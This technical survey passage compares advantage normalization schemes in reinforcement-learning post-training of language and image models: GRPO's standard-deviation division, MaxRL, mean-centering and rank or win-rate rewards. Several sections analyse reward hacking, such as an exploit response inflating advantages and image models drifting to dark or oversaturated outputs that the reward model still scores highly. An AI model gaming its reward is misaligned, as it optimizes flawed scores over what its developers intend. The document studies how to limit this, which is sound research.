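log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, so 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Up to a constant, log p is therefore the sum over k of pass@k / k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1, while MaxRL with groups of size G keeps the first G − 1 terms. Larger groups normally only reduce noise, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p.

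One can also choose an objective first and derive the advantages from it. Davis and Recht set the gap bₘ − aₘ equal to h′(m/(G − 1)), which reproduces any smooth h as the group grows. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* gives a version that is simpler to code, which multiplies the mean-centered advantage by the derivative of the desired objective, evaluated at the group's observed success rate. The resulting estimate is generally biased in small groups.

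That paper uses its method to explain a heuristic that engineers use to give easy prompts less weight, which is to multiply GRPO's advantages by 1 − μ. The objective becomes arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)), which gives a prompt weight √((1 − p)/p). This weight is still about 10 at p = 0.01 but falls to 0.1 at p = 0.99. The paper also considers adding an entropy bonus, which is largest when right and wrong answers are equally likely. If the bonus is strong enough, the objective peaks at a success rate below 1. The usual claim that all these objectives have the same best policy therefore holds only for those that keep increasing in p.

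### What a single group contributes

Large-group formulas can mislead, because most training uses groups of 8 or 16. Bay and Yearick derived the exact update for one group. If k of G responses are right, standardization gives each right response an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G − k)). Adding up the weighted gradients gives

update = s · (g₊ − g₋), with s = √(k(G − k))/G

where g₊ and g₋ are now averages over the sampled responses. The number s is the group's standard deviation, the same number that GRPO divides by. Without the division, the update is s²(g₊ − g₋). In a group of eight, a single right answer gives s = 0.33, and an even split gives s = 0.5. The group with one right answer thus gets 66% of the evenly split group's multiplier under standardization and 44% under mean-centering.

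Small groups weaken the emphasis on hard prompts. Bay and Yearick calculate that at p = 0.05, a group of 8 produces, on average, only 54% of the large-group gradient. Reaching 95% takes 69 responses, compared with 11 for a prompt at p = 0.5. This happens because the success rate measured in a group of G responses cannot fall between 0 and 1/G. If one response in eight is right, the code treats the prompt as if p were 0.125, even if the true value is 0.01.

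The table shows the weight on ∇p for four divisors, calculated with Davis and Recht's formula. The first number in each cell is for the large-group limit, and the second is for groups of 8.

| Centered score divided by | Objective in large groups | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mean-centering) | p | 1 → 0.88 | 1 → 0.88 | 1 → 0.88 | 1 → 0.88 |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 10 → 2.6 | 4.6 → 2.5 | 2 → 1.9 | 10 → 2.6 |
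| Mean (MaxRL) | log p | 100 → 6.8 | 20 → 6.0 | 2 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 101 → 7.8 | 21 → 7.1 | 4 → 4.0 | 101 → 7.8 |

In the limit of large groups, standardization weights a gain at a success rate of p = 0.01 five times as much as one at p = 0.5. With groups of 8, it weights the gain at p = 0.01 only 1.4 times as much. At this group size, GRPO's weight cannot exceed √7 ≈ 2.65 and MaxRL's cannot exceed 7, however low the success rate.

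Bay and Yearick also estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems, each with the success rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 over 64 attempts. They computed each problem's share of the total gradient, assuming that the contrast g₊ − g₋ has the same size for every problem. With large groups, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total under mean-centering and 24.7% under standardization. The gradient share of problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. With groups of 8, the extreme problems' share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, so the shift is modest at common group sizes.

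### Silent groups

If all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. A group is silent with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The chance that eight responses are all right or all wrong is under 1% at p = 0.5, 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. On the Big-Math success rates, 44% of groups of 8 and 17% of groups of 64 would give no learning signal because all their rewards would be the same. About 11% of the problems were solved in none or all of the 64 attempts, so at those observed rates no group size would produce a mix of right and wrong answers.

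*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards silent groups, those whose responses are all right or all wrong, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. It does this because more prompts become fully solved during training, so fewer contribute to each update and the gradient gets noisier. The system reached the same performance faster with the filter, but the extra responses take computing time. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, found that filtering raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks by 1.6 to 1.7 points after the same number of updates, but needed 2.4 to 2.9 times as many responses.

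Okonkwo and colleagues prove that filtering out silent groups only rescales the existing objective, and they are right about the expected update. A silent group contributes nothing whether or not it stays in the batch, so removing it changes only the number by which the code divides the total. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering biases training toward a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems, because it usually removes very hard and very easy prompts. Hard prompts do lose signal, as the paper describes, but small groups cause that loss, and it occurs without the filter too. The paper's remedy, sampling more responses for harder prompts, addresses that cause directly.

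If a prompt is resampled until its group contains both right and wrong answers, the prompt always contributes. This divides its weight by the probability that any one group is mixed. With standardization and groups of 8, the weight rises from 2.5 to 7.3 at p = 0.05 and from 2.6 to 34 at p = 0.01.

This distinction matters for Bay and Yearick's controlled training run, in which they trained 6,000 toy policies, one per prompt, each with a single parameter that sets its success rate. The starting difficulties came from Big-Math, and training lasted 150 steps with groups of 8. On the quarter of prompts that started out hardest, the mean success rate reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with mean-centering. A third version, which redrew silent groups, was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Because each prompt had its own policy, this version could only redraw by sampling the same prompt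 again, unlike DAPO's filter.

The run confirms the formulas but provides little evidence about language models, where all prompts share parameters and progress on one can help or hurt another. Standardization also makes updates at least twice as long at the same learning rate, because it multiplies the contrast by s instead of s², and s never exceeds 0.5. Some of GRPO's lead on hard prompts may come from this general speedup.

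### A bias among the groups that remain

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines only groups with both right and wrong answers. In these groups, the observed mean overestimates the success rate of a hard prompt, because groups with no right answer are excluded. When p = 0.05 and each group has eight responses, the observed mean averages 0.149. For easy prompts, the mean underestimates the success rate. Yang and colleagues conclude that mean-centered advantages give too little credit to right answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones.

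The calculation is correct, but it does not show that mean-centering follows the wrong objective. In the same example, a right response should get an advantage of 0.95 and gets 0.83 on average, which is seven eighths of the correct value. Mean-centering differs from leave-one-out by this same harmless factor on every prompt. A wrong response gets −0.145 in a mixed group and 0 in a silent group, when it should get −0.05. Averaged over all groups, these two errors cancel except for the same factor of seven eighths. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the baseline is unbiased when silent groups are included.

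With standardization, the finite-group error does change the objective. A right response to the same prompt should get a standardized reward of √(0.95/0.05) = 4.36, but in a group of eight it can get at most 2.65. The same shortfall leaves only 54% of the large-group gradient.

Yang and colleagues correct for the error by tracking the policy's accuracy over time and giving harder prompts more weight. Adding this correction to GRPO and its variants improved results on five math benchmarks. For mean-centered training, at least, the correction is better described as a deliberate preference for hard prompts, because the original update already follows the success rate without bias.

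### Difficulty bias or adaptive step size

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the effect of dividing by the standard deviation a "question-level difficulty bias". Reinforcement learning code has long standardized advantages, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch, which changes the size of the update but not the relative weights of the prompts. Using a separate standard deviation for each prompt changes those weights. The word "bias" is accurate if the aim is to raise the average success rate. But the paper's experiments with Dr. GRPO also removed the division by response length, so they cannot show how much harm dividing by the standard deviation does by itself.

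Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as an adaptive step size. Their argument concerns curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot, so a standard choice is a step size inversely proportional to the curvature. They prove that, close to the current parameters, the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most

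(5/2) X² √(p(1 − p))

where X measures the size of the model's features. A prompt that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves lies on a flat part of the curve, where a longer step is safe, and dividing by the standard deviation provides one. Exactly at the current point, an even lower bound holds, proportional to p(1 − p), which might suggest dividing by the variance. But such a step could be long enough to leave the flat region. The standardized step stays within the neighborhood where the square-root bound applies.

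The proof that this speeds up convergence needs strong assumptions:

- Each question has exactly one correct response, which means one exact sequence of tokens, not just one correct final answer.
- The policy is log-linear: its features are fixed, and training adjusts only how it weights them.
- The algorithm knows the exact gradient and standard deviation for each prompt.
- The features of different prompts are orthogonal, so an update on one prompt leaves the others unchanged.

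Under these conditions, Ge and colleagues bound how large the gradient can remain after a given number of steps. GRPO's bound is REINFORCE's bound multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation over prompts and steps. GRPO's guarantee is therefore better when that average is below 0.4, the value for a prompt solved 20% or 80% of the time. If all prompts stayed near a 50% solve rate, GRPO's guarantee would be worse. Both results are upper bounds, so proving that REINFORCE is slower would require a lower bound on its remaining gradient.

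Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model on GSM8K with groups of 8 and compared GRPO, mean-centering, and division by one standard deviation for the whole batch. Training went through three phases:

1. For the first 100 steps the methods performed alike. Many groups were silent, and the remaining prompts had similar success rates, so separate divisors made little difference.
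2. Between steps 100 and 300 the prompts' success rates spread out, and GRPO pulled ahead of mean-centering by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones.
3. From step 300 to step 500 the gap narrowed but did not close. The gradients of different prompts had become more correlated, and accuracy on the easy problems was near its ceiling.

A 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar advantage when it trained on harder problems. When it trained on problems it could already mostly solve, the differences between the three methods' results were within the normal variation between runs.

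In that last experiment, a fourth method, which Ge and colleagues call IS-GRPO, kept a small lead. It selects prompts with probability proportional to their standard deviation, then applies the usual standardized update. The selection multiplies a prompt's expected weight by √(p(1 − p)) and the update divides by the same number, so the two cancel and IS-GRPO optimizes the plain average success rate, apart from errors in its estimates. Its lead suggests that a method can keep the longer steps without adopting the arcsine objective if it less often selects the prompts that benefit from them.

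Two other papers criticize the division. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues that it breaks convergence guarantees unless the standard deviation equals 1 for every prompt. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' proof, because orthogonal prompts involve no trade-offs for the weights to affect. In a real model, helping one prompt can hurt another, and a policy that balances these effects under one set of weights may not do so under another. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a prompt's standardized gradient can grow in inverse proportion to the prompt's reward variance. The division enlarges signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make that prompt's own update less reliable, but it does make prompts with little signal add more noise to the update that all prompts share.

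### How much the choice matters in training

Davis and Recht argue that every increasing h has the same optimum, but this argument concerns the end of training. During training on a single prompt, the choice of h changes only the step size, while with many prompts, they say, its practical effects are hard to guess.

Some experiments find hardly any difference between subtracting the mean and also dividing by the standard deviation. *BNPO* (Xiao, Zhang and Cao, 2025) divides the centered score by the density of a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. One setting of the distribution gives mean-centering and another gives GRPO, up to a constant. BNPO refits the curve during training to reduce gradient noise, so its objective keeps changing. On four math benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.1 with REINFORCE and a baseline, 47.1 with GRPO and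 48.0 with BNPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages were 38.9, 38.4 and 39.5.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports much larger differences, especially when most prompts start with low success rates. One experiment trained an image classifier with a reward of 1 for the correct label, a task where the exact gradient of log p is available for comparison. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to exact training on log p as the number of samples grew. Another experiment trained small models to solve mazes, using a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 responses per maze beat leave-one-out with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. The policies that Davis and Recht describe may share an optimum, but some training rules do not get near it in a reasonable time.

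The gains on language models were smaller but consistent. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on about 50,000 math problems with groups of 16. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks. The difference was larger in pass@k for large k, which is the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. GRPO often lowered this chance below the original model's, while MaxRL improved on both the original model and the GRPO version in seven of eight comparisons.

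The paper suggests that GRPO's rising weight near p = 1 may contribute to this loss, since the policy keeps reinforcing answers to problems it has nearly mastered. That cannot be the whole explanation, because leave-one-out, whose weight is the same at every success rate, also suffered a severe drop in pass@k when a 360-million-parameter model trained for many passes over GSM8K. Both methods give hard prompts far less weight than MaxRL does, which is a more likely common cause. MaxRL's heavier weighting is risky if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, because a rare false pass on a hard prompt gets the same large weight as a real success.

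## Dividing by the standard deviation when scores are graded

Reward models, rubrics and counts of passed tests produce graded scores, which can take many values. Two policies can have the same mean score on a prompt but very different standard deviations. The derivation of the arcsine objective for right-or-wrong answers therefore doesn't apply to graded scores, because it requires the mean to determine the standard deviation.

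### The update for one prompt and for many

Let J be the current policy's mean score on a prompt and σ the standard deviation of its scores. In a large group, the sample mean is close to J and the sample standard deviation is close to σ, so the expected standardized update is

E[((R − J)/σ) ∇ log π] = (1/σ) E[R ∇ log π] = ∇J / σ

J drops out because a baseline adds nothing to the gradient on average, and σ comes outside the expectation because it is the same for every response. Dividing the gradient by σ, a positive number, changes its length but not its direction. A policy trained on one prompt in small steps therefore follows the same path with or without the division, only at a different speed.

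With many prompts, the update is the sum of each prompt's ∇J/σ, so prompts with a smaller σ get more weight. Suppose that raising a shared parameter by one unit raises the mean score by 1 on a first prompt, where σ is 1, and lowers it by 0.1 on a second, where σ is 0.05. Mean-centering gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it raises the parameter. Standardization gives 1/1 − 0.1/0.05 = −1, so it lowers the parameter, and the policy loses ten times as much reward on the first prompt as it gains on the second. This makes sense if the scorer uses a narrower scale on the second prompt, but not if the responses to that prompt are about equally good.

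### Why there is usually no effective objective

A field of the form w∇J is the gradient of some function only if its mixed derivatives agree. For any two parameters θᵢ and θⱼ, this requires

∂ᵢ(w ∂ⱼJ) = ∂ⱼ(w ∂ᵢJ)

The second derivatives of J cancel, which leaves ∂ᵢw ∂ⱼJ = ∂ⱼw ∂ᵢJ. So ∇w is parallel to ∇J, and a small parameter change that leaves J the same must also leave w the same. Wherever ∇J is not zero, w is therefore locally a function of J alone. For standardization w = 1/σ, so the standard deviation can depend on the policy only through the mean. This condition holds whenever scores take only two values, such as 0 and 1.

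Three possible scores are enough to violate it. A policy that scores 0, ½ and 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.354. A policy that scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Now consider a round trip between them:

1. From the first policy, raise the mean by 0.01. In units of σ, this is a gain of about 0.028.
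2. Widen the spread to that of the second policy without changing the mean. This counts for nothing.
3. Lower the mean by 0.01, at a cost of about 0.020.
4. Narrow the spread again, which also counts for nothing.

The policy returns to where it started, but the net gain is 0.008. Any function of the policy must have the same value at the start and end of a round trip, so the standardized update is not the gradient of any function.

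On a single prompt this hardly matters, because every small step along ∇J/σ still raises J. With several prompts, the average score can fall, as in the shared-parameter example. Each prompt's σ also isn't a fixed unit for measuring its progress, because σ changes with the policy.

### The largest possible advantage

However high a response scores, its standardized advantage cannot exceed √(G − 1). To prove this, let dᵢ = rᵢ − μ. These differences sum to zero, so the other G − 1 differences add up to −dᵢ. Numbers with a given sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the squares of the others add up to at least dᵢ²/(G − 1). Hence

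G s² ≥ dᵢ² + dᵢ²/(G − 1) = dᵢ² · G/(G − 1)

and therefore |dᵢ|/s ≤ √(G − 1). The limit is 2.65 for groups of 8 and 3.87 for groups of 16, and a response reaches it when all the others tie.

In the earlier group with seven honest responses and one exploit that scored 5.0, the exploit's standardized advantage was 2.62, already close to the cap. If the exploit scored 500 instead, its standardized advantage would rise only to 2.65, while its mean-centered advantage would rise from 3.24 to 436. The cap limits how far one extreme score can move the policy in one update.

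The exploit receives 100% of the group's positive weight, as it does under mean-centering. A higher exploit score also shrinks the differences between the honest responses' standardized advantages. The best and worst honest responses differ by 0.48 when the exploit scores 5.0 and by 0.004 when it scores 500.

In small groups, dividing by the standard deviation can also change the direction of the update for a single prompt, because an exploit inflates the standard deviation only in the groups where it appears. Suppose 1% of responses exploit a flaw and score 5.0, and the rest score 1.2 or 1.0 with equal probability. With mean-centering alone, the average advantage of an exploit is 63 times that of a response that scores 1.2. Standardization in very large groups gives the same ratio, but in groups of 8 it reduces the ratio to about 3. This is because most groups of 8 contain no exploit, and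 in those groups, dividing by the small standard deviation enlarges the advantages produced by the gap between 1.2 and 1.0. Small groups therefore give some protection against rare outliers, but lose it as the exploit becomes common.

### Random outcomes and overconfidence

The single-prompt result also fails when a random event affects all the scores in a group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied models that predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, so a prediction of 0.7 earned log 0.7 if the event happened and log 0.3 if it did not. The average reward is highest when the prediction equals the true probability.

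The first experiment was a toy setup with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, and the model output a number from 0.01 to 0.99. With GRPO, it learned to output 0.99 when the true probability was above one half and 0.01 when it was below. Without the division by the standard deviation, its predictions closely matched the true probabilities.

The second experiment used real data. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, predicted whether reducing a given gene's activity would have a strong effect on a set of other genes in human cells. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Leave-one-out and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) do not divide by the group's standard deviation either. PPO estimates its baseline with a separately trained model.

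| Method | Calibration error, toy data | Calibration error, gene data |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy would not have revealed the problem. With every prediction above 0.5 counted as a yes, all four methods were right 75% of the time on the toy data and 67% or 68% of the time on the gene data. But GRPO was worse at ranking cases by likelihood. On the gene data, GRPO's reward on held-out examples began to fall early in training, even though training was meant to raise it.

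The cause is that all the responses in a group face the same recorded outcome. Let t be the true probability and q a prediction. Bereket and Leskovec show that in a large group the expected standardized advantage of q is approximately

t · (r(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − t) · (r(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀

where r(q, 1) is the reward if the event occurs and r(q, 0) the reward if it does not, while μ₁, σ₁, μ₀ and σ₀ are the means and standard deviations of the group's rewards in each case. When most predictions are above one half, the rewards vary more if the event fails to occur, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁. Dividing by σ₀ then weakens the penalty for overconfidence.

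A policy whose predictions all lie close to q shows how far this goes. Let τ be the standard deviation of its predictions. The reward log q changes at rate 1/q and log(1 − q) at rate 1/(1 − q), so σ₁ is about τ/q and σ₀ about τ/(1 − q). Without the division, the upward push on q is

t/q − (1 − t)/(1 − q)

which is zero exactly when q = t. The division multiplies the first term by q/τ and the second by (1 − q)/τ, which leaves

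(2t − 1)/τ

The prediction q has canceled out. If t is above one half, the update raises q however high it already is, which explains why the toy model reached 0.99. Each recorded outcome now counts equally toward raising or lowering the prediction, so the more frequent outcome determines the direction. The same cancellation occurs with any smooth reward that favors higher predictions when the event happens and lower ones when it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in simulations with a reward based on squared error.

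If each response were scored against its own independently drawn outcome, the group's standard deviation would reflect both possible outcomes, and the update from a large group would again follow ∇J. But real experiments usually have only one recorded outcome per question. The same problem could arise if one randomly chosen rater scored a whole group. Dividing by the standard deviation would then give a rater with mild preferences as much influence as one with strong preferences.

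### Near-ties, noise and bias

Standardization enlarges the small score differences in a near-tie, and *RAGEN-2* analyzes the case where some of them are random noise. It treats each observed score as the response's average score plus noise of variance ν², which would come out differently if the same response were scored again. If V is the variance of the observed scores for the prompt, the mean squared error of the standardized gradient is at least

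(1/G) · (ν²/V) · E‖∇ log π‖²

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the variance of the noise in each score from ν² to ν²/V, where V is the total variance of the scores. V includes the noise, so the ratio never exceeds 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ratio is about 1%. It rises to 50% if the real differences are as small as the noise, and to 100% if there are none. With mean-centering alone, the noise adds the same amount to the gradient in all three cases.

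This bound doesn't cover systematic errors in the reward model, which are more worrying than noise. A typical reward model always gives the same response the same score, so ν² is zero and the bound is uninformative. The model's errors are consistent biases, for instance toward longer answers, and they push the parameters in the same direction at every step. *RAGEN-2* also proves that independent, zero-mean updates typically move the parameters a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps. A steady push moves them in proportion to the number of steps, so after 100 steps a bias has moved them 100 times the length of one update, compared with about 10 times for noise of the same size per step.

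### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that standardization causes reward hacking. Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev with groups of 8 images per prompt. With the reward model UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, another image reward model, the images became heavily oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160.

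Images for the same prompt often receive almost identical scores. Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO turns the small differences between these scores into an "illusory advantage", which trains the policy to produce trivial features that the reward model scores highly. They note that HPSv2, whose scores were more tightly clustered than the other reward model's, also led to earlier reward hacking. This fits their explanation, but the two reward models also differ in other ways, including their flaws.

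Their remedy replaces the scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The code then standardizes the win rates.

Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, which makes the standard deviation larger. Wang and colleagues say this is why win rates help, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the extra spread, so it cannot explain the benefit. If the comparisons put eight images in a consistent order, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the top image always gets a standardized advantage of 1.53, the same as the top response in the earlier group of near-ties. Win rates therefore still give near-ties full-sized updates. They can help by limiting outliers, since a lone high score gets 1.53 instead of up to 2.65, or by ordering the images more accurately.

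The original model scored 61.3 on UniGenBench, which tests whether an image contains what the prompt describes. It scored 58.8 after training on HPSv2 scores, 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward scores, and 69.5 after training with Pref-GRPO. Images from the Pref-GRPO model showed neither the dark style nor the oversaturation.

In a control run, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, keeping the reward model the same. The drift toward dark images became much weaker, but the benchmark score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. Most of the benchmark gain therefore came from the pairwise reward model, while the change to win rates reduced the visible reward hacking.

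The evidence about reward hacking comes mainly from looking at sample images. The model trained on HPSv2 produced visibly oversaturated images, yet it scored higher than the original model on all four automatic image-quality measures. The reported comparisons do not include a run that keeps the scores but drops the division by the standard deviation, which would test the illusory advantage more directly.

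### Giving large gaps even more weight

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two groups of four images, one scoring 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 and the other 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The gaps between scores are ten times as large in the first group, but standardization gives both groups the advantages −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

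Mean-centering would preserve the factor of ten. Sun and colleagues go further and use

Aᵢ = sign(rᵢ − μ) · |rᵢ − μ|^(1+γ)

with γ above zero. If γ = 1, a gap ten times smaller counts a hundred times less. They derive the formula by asking which small change to the policy gains the most reward for a given cost. With the usual measure of cost, the best change in a response's probability is proportional to that probability times the response's advantage. If changes are cheaper for responses with large advantages, the best change grows faster than the advantage. To keep the size of the updates stable, they also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

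The baseline was DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, and the reward combined HPS-v2.1 with a measure of how well the image matches the text. On GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colors and positions, the original FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.66. Training with DanceGRPO lowered this to 0.54, while the new method reached 0.67. The new method also achieved higher training rewards than DanceGRPO, so weaker optimization does not explain its higher GenEval score. On a benchmark with long prompts, however, the new method scored 68.3, below the original model's 69.2.

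The comparison changed both the exponent and the divisor, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Using the exponent also assumes that responses with large advantages are safer to reinforce, which is plausible when the reward model's errors are small and frequent. But when a flaw produces a few very high scores, as in the group with the exploit, the exponent amplifies the responses that exploit the flaw.

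### What the division is good for

The simplest alternative is a fixed multiplier. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained language models on writing, instruction following and decision support, with graded rewards between 0 and 1 and groups of 16. They used

Aᵢ = 6 · (rᵢ − μ)

which amounts to dividing by a constant standard deviation of about 0.17. A group with a standard deviation of 0.02 then gets advantages about an eighth as large as standardization would give it. They dropped the division to avoid unstable rescaling when a group's scores vary little, and chose the factor 6 to keep typical advantages at their usual size. All four models they trained improved, by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points on five benchmarks. The training recipe therefore works without the division, although these before-and-after results do not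 show how it would have done with it. Weng and colleagues report that a separate comparison supported the removal.

A fixed multiplier is easy to choose for rewards between 0 and 1, but harder when the range of scores is unknown or changes during training. Sun and colleagues point out that mean-centered advantages grow and shrink with the reward's scale, so a change of scale can make updates explode or slow learning. When a training run mixes a grader that scores from 0 to 10 with one that scores from 0 to 1, dividing by the standard deviation also stops the first from dominating. A separate constant for each grader would do the same without enlarging the differences between nearly tied scores.

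The argument from scale is weaker for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because a given gap between two rewards should mean the same strength of preference on every prompt. Dividing by each group's standard deviation discards this common unit, but it is still useful if the reward model's gaps are not comparable across prompts.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, argue that standardization also makes reward hacking harder. Their method trains on math problems with an ordinary checker. When every response to a problem is wrong, it turns to a reward model that scores each step of the solution, and standardizes scores derived from these steps. If a habit changes every score c for a prompt to a·c + b, with a above zero, the mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s. The advantages then stay the same:

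((a·c + b) − (aμ + b)) / (a·s) = (c − μ)/s

A habit that raises or stretches all the scores equally therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. Subtracting the mean already removes the effect of b, so the division adds only invariance to a. Neither step stops a policy from acquiring the habit. While only some responses in a group have it, they score above the others and get positive advantages. The scores shift uniformly only once nearly all responses have the habit.

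The experiments in *VeriGate* do not isolate the effect of the division either. One baseline trained directly on the product of the step scores. It averaged 0.51 on the reward model used in training but 0.03 on an independent one, a clear sign of hacking. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. But the baseline was also a variant of GRPO, and VeriGate differs from it in several other ways, including when it uses the reward model. Using the step scores only when every response was wrong raised the baseline's accuracy on a math benchmark from 14.2% to 39.6%, close to VeriGate's 41.6%.

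A better argument for the division is that it adjusts the step size. Ge and colleagues made this argument for right-or-wrong answers, and part of it carries over to graded scores. The curvature of the mean score is

∇²J = E[R · (∇²π/π)]

Probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇²π/π is zero and we can replace R with R − J. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the curvature to σ times a number that does not depend on the scores. *RAGEN-2* proves a similar limit for the gradient. A longer step is therefore less likely to overshoot where σ is small, but it may not be useful. With graded scores, a small σ can mean that the responses are equally good or that the reward model does not distinguish between them.

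### Other divisors

Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch keeps the size of the updates steady without reweighting the prompts. Another compromise is to increase ε, the constant that training code adds to each group's standard deviation s. The advantage is (rᵢ − μ)/(s + ε), which is nearly standardized when s is much larger than ε and close to (rᵢ − μ)/ε when s is much smaller. A larger ε limits how much the division amplifies small differences between scores, but its value must suit the scale of the scores.

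The table applies these options to the two earlier groups of eight, the one with the exploit and the one with scores from 1.00 to 1.07. The batch contains only these two groups, and its standard deviation is computed from the mean-centered scores.

| Rule | Exploit's advantage | Top near-tie's advantage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centering | 3.24 | 0.035 | 93 |
| Divide by group s | 2.62 | 1.53 | 1.7 |
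| Divide by group s + 0.1 | 2.42 | 0.28 | 8.5 |
| Divide by group s + 1 | 1.45 | 0.034 | 42 |
| Divide by batch s | 3.70 | 0.040 | 93 |
| Square the centered score, keep its sign | 10.5 | 0.0012 | 8,600 |

Using the batch's standard deviation keeps the near-tie's advantages small, but it also removes the cap of √(G − 1) on advantages in each group, and the exploit's advantage rises to 3.70. An extreme score on one prompt also now shrinks the advantages on all the others. If the exploit scored 500, the top near-tie's advantage would fall from 0.040 to 0.0003. A larger batch would weaken this effect but not remove it.

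### Filtering out prompts with little variance

Training code can also leave near-ties out of the update. *RAGEN-2* ranks the prompts in a batch by the variance of their scores and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. Unlike removing silent groups, removing near-ties changes the expected update, because near-ties contribute to it. The paper notes that the filtered gradient is generally biased relative to the original objective.

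The researchers tested the filter mainly on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with two grid games and two kinds of math task. With GRPO, it raised the best success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.1% to 21.1%, but lowered it by 3 points on a navigation game. The average gain over the four tasks was 3.7 points with GRPO and 0.8 points with Dr. GRPO, as expected if the filter mainly undid the harm of the division. But the average gain was 6.9 points with PPO, which doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation, so the filter must also help in some other way. *RAGEN-2* proposes that the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output push equally on every prompt, and outweigh the reward when scores are nearly tied.

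High variance does not guarantee a useful signal. In the navigation game, the filter helped while up to half of the moves were random, but not when 80% or more were, because the scores then varied mostly by luck. Outliers can also produce high variance. In a batch of the two groups of eight, the group with the exploit accounts for more than 99.9% of the total variance, so the filter would keep that group and discard the near-ties.

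## Replacing reward-model scores with ranks or win rates

Ranking fixes the spread of a group's advantages in advance, so neither an extreme score nor a cluster of near-ties can change it. With evenly spaced ranks, a response's expected advantage depends only on its win rate against the current policy.

### The win rate behind evenly spaced ranks

Let ρᵢ be a response's rank in its group, with 1 for the highest score. Advantages that run evenly from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst are

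Aᵢ = 2 − 4(ρᵢ − 1)/(G − 1)

Here ρᵢ − 1 is the number of groupmates that score higher. If ŵᵢ is the fraction of groupmates that the response beats, the formula becomes

Aᵢ = 4(ŵᵢ − ½)

The groupmates are independent draws from the current policy, so for a given response y, the average of ŵᵢ is W(y), the probability that y outscores another draw, with a tie counting as half a win. The expected advantage is exactly 4(W(y) − ½), even in a group of two.

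The expected update is then 4 Σ W(y) ∇π(y | x). With W held fixed, this is four times the gradient of the new policy's win rate against the current one. After the step, W changes because it is measured against the improved policy. The update is the linear case of the quantile rewriting from evolution strategies, so in general it has no effective objective.

The effect of a given score gap changes as the policy changes. The difference between two responses' expected advantages is four times the probability that a new response sampled from the current policy scores between them, with some adjustment for ties. Early in training, few responses may score between 4 and 5, so a gap between those scores has little effect on the advantages. The effect becomes much larger once most responses score in that range.

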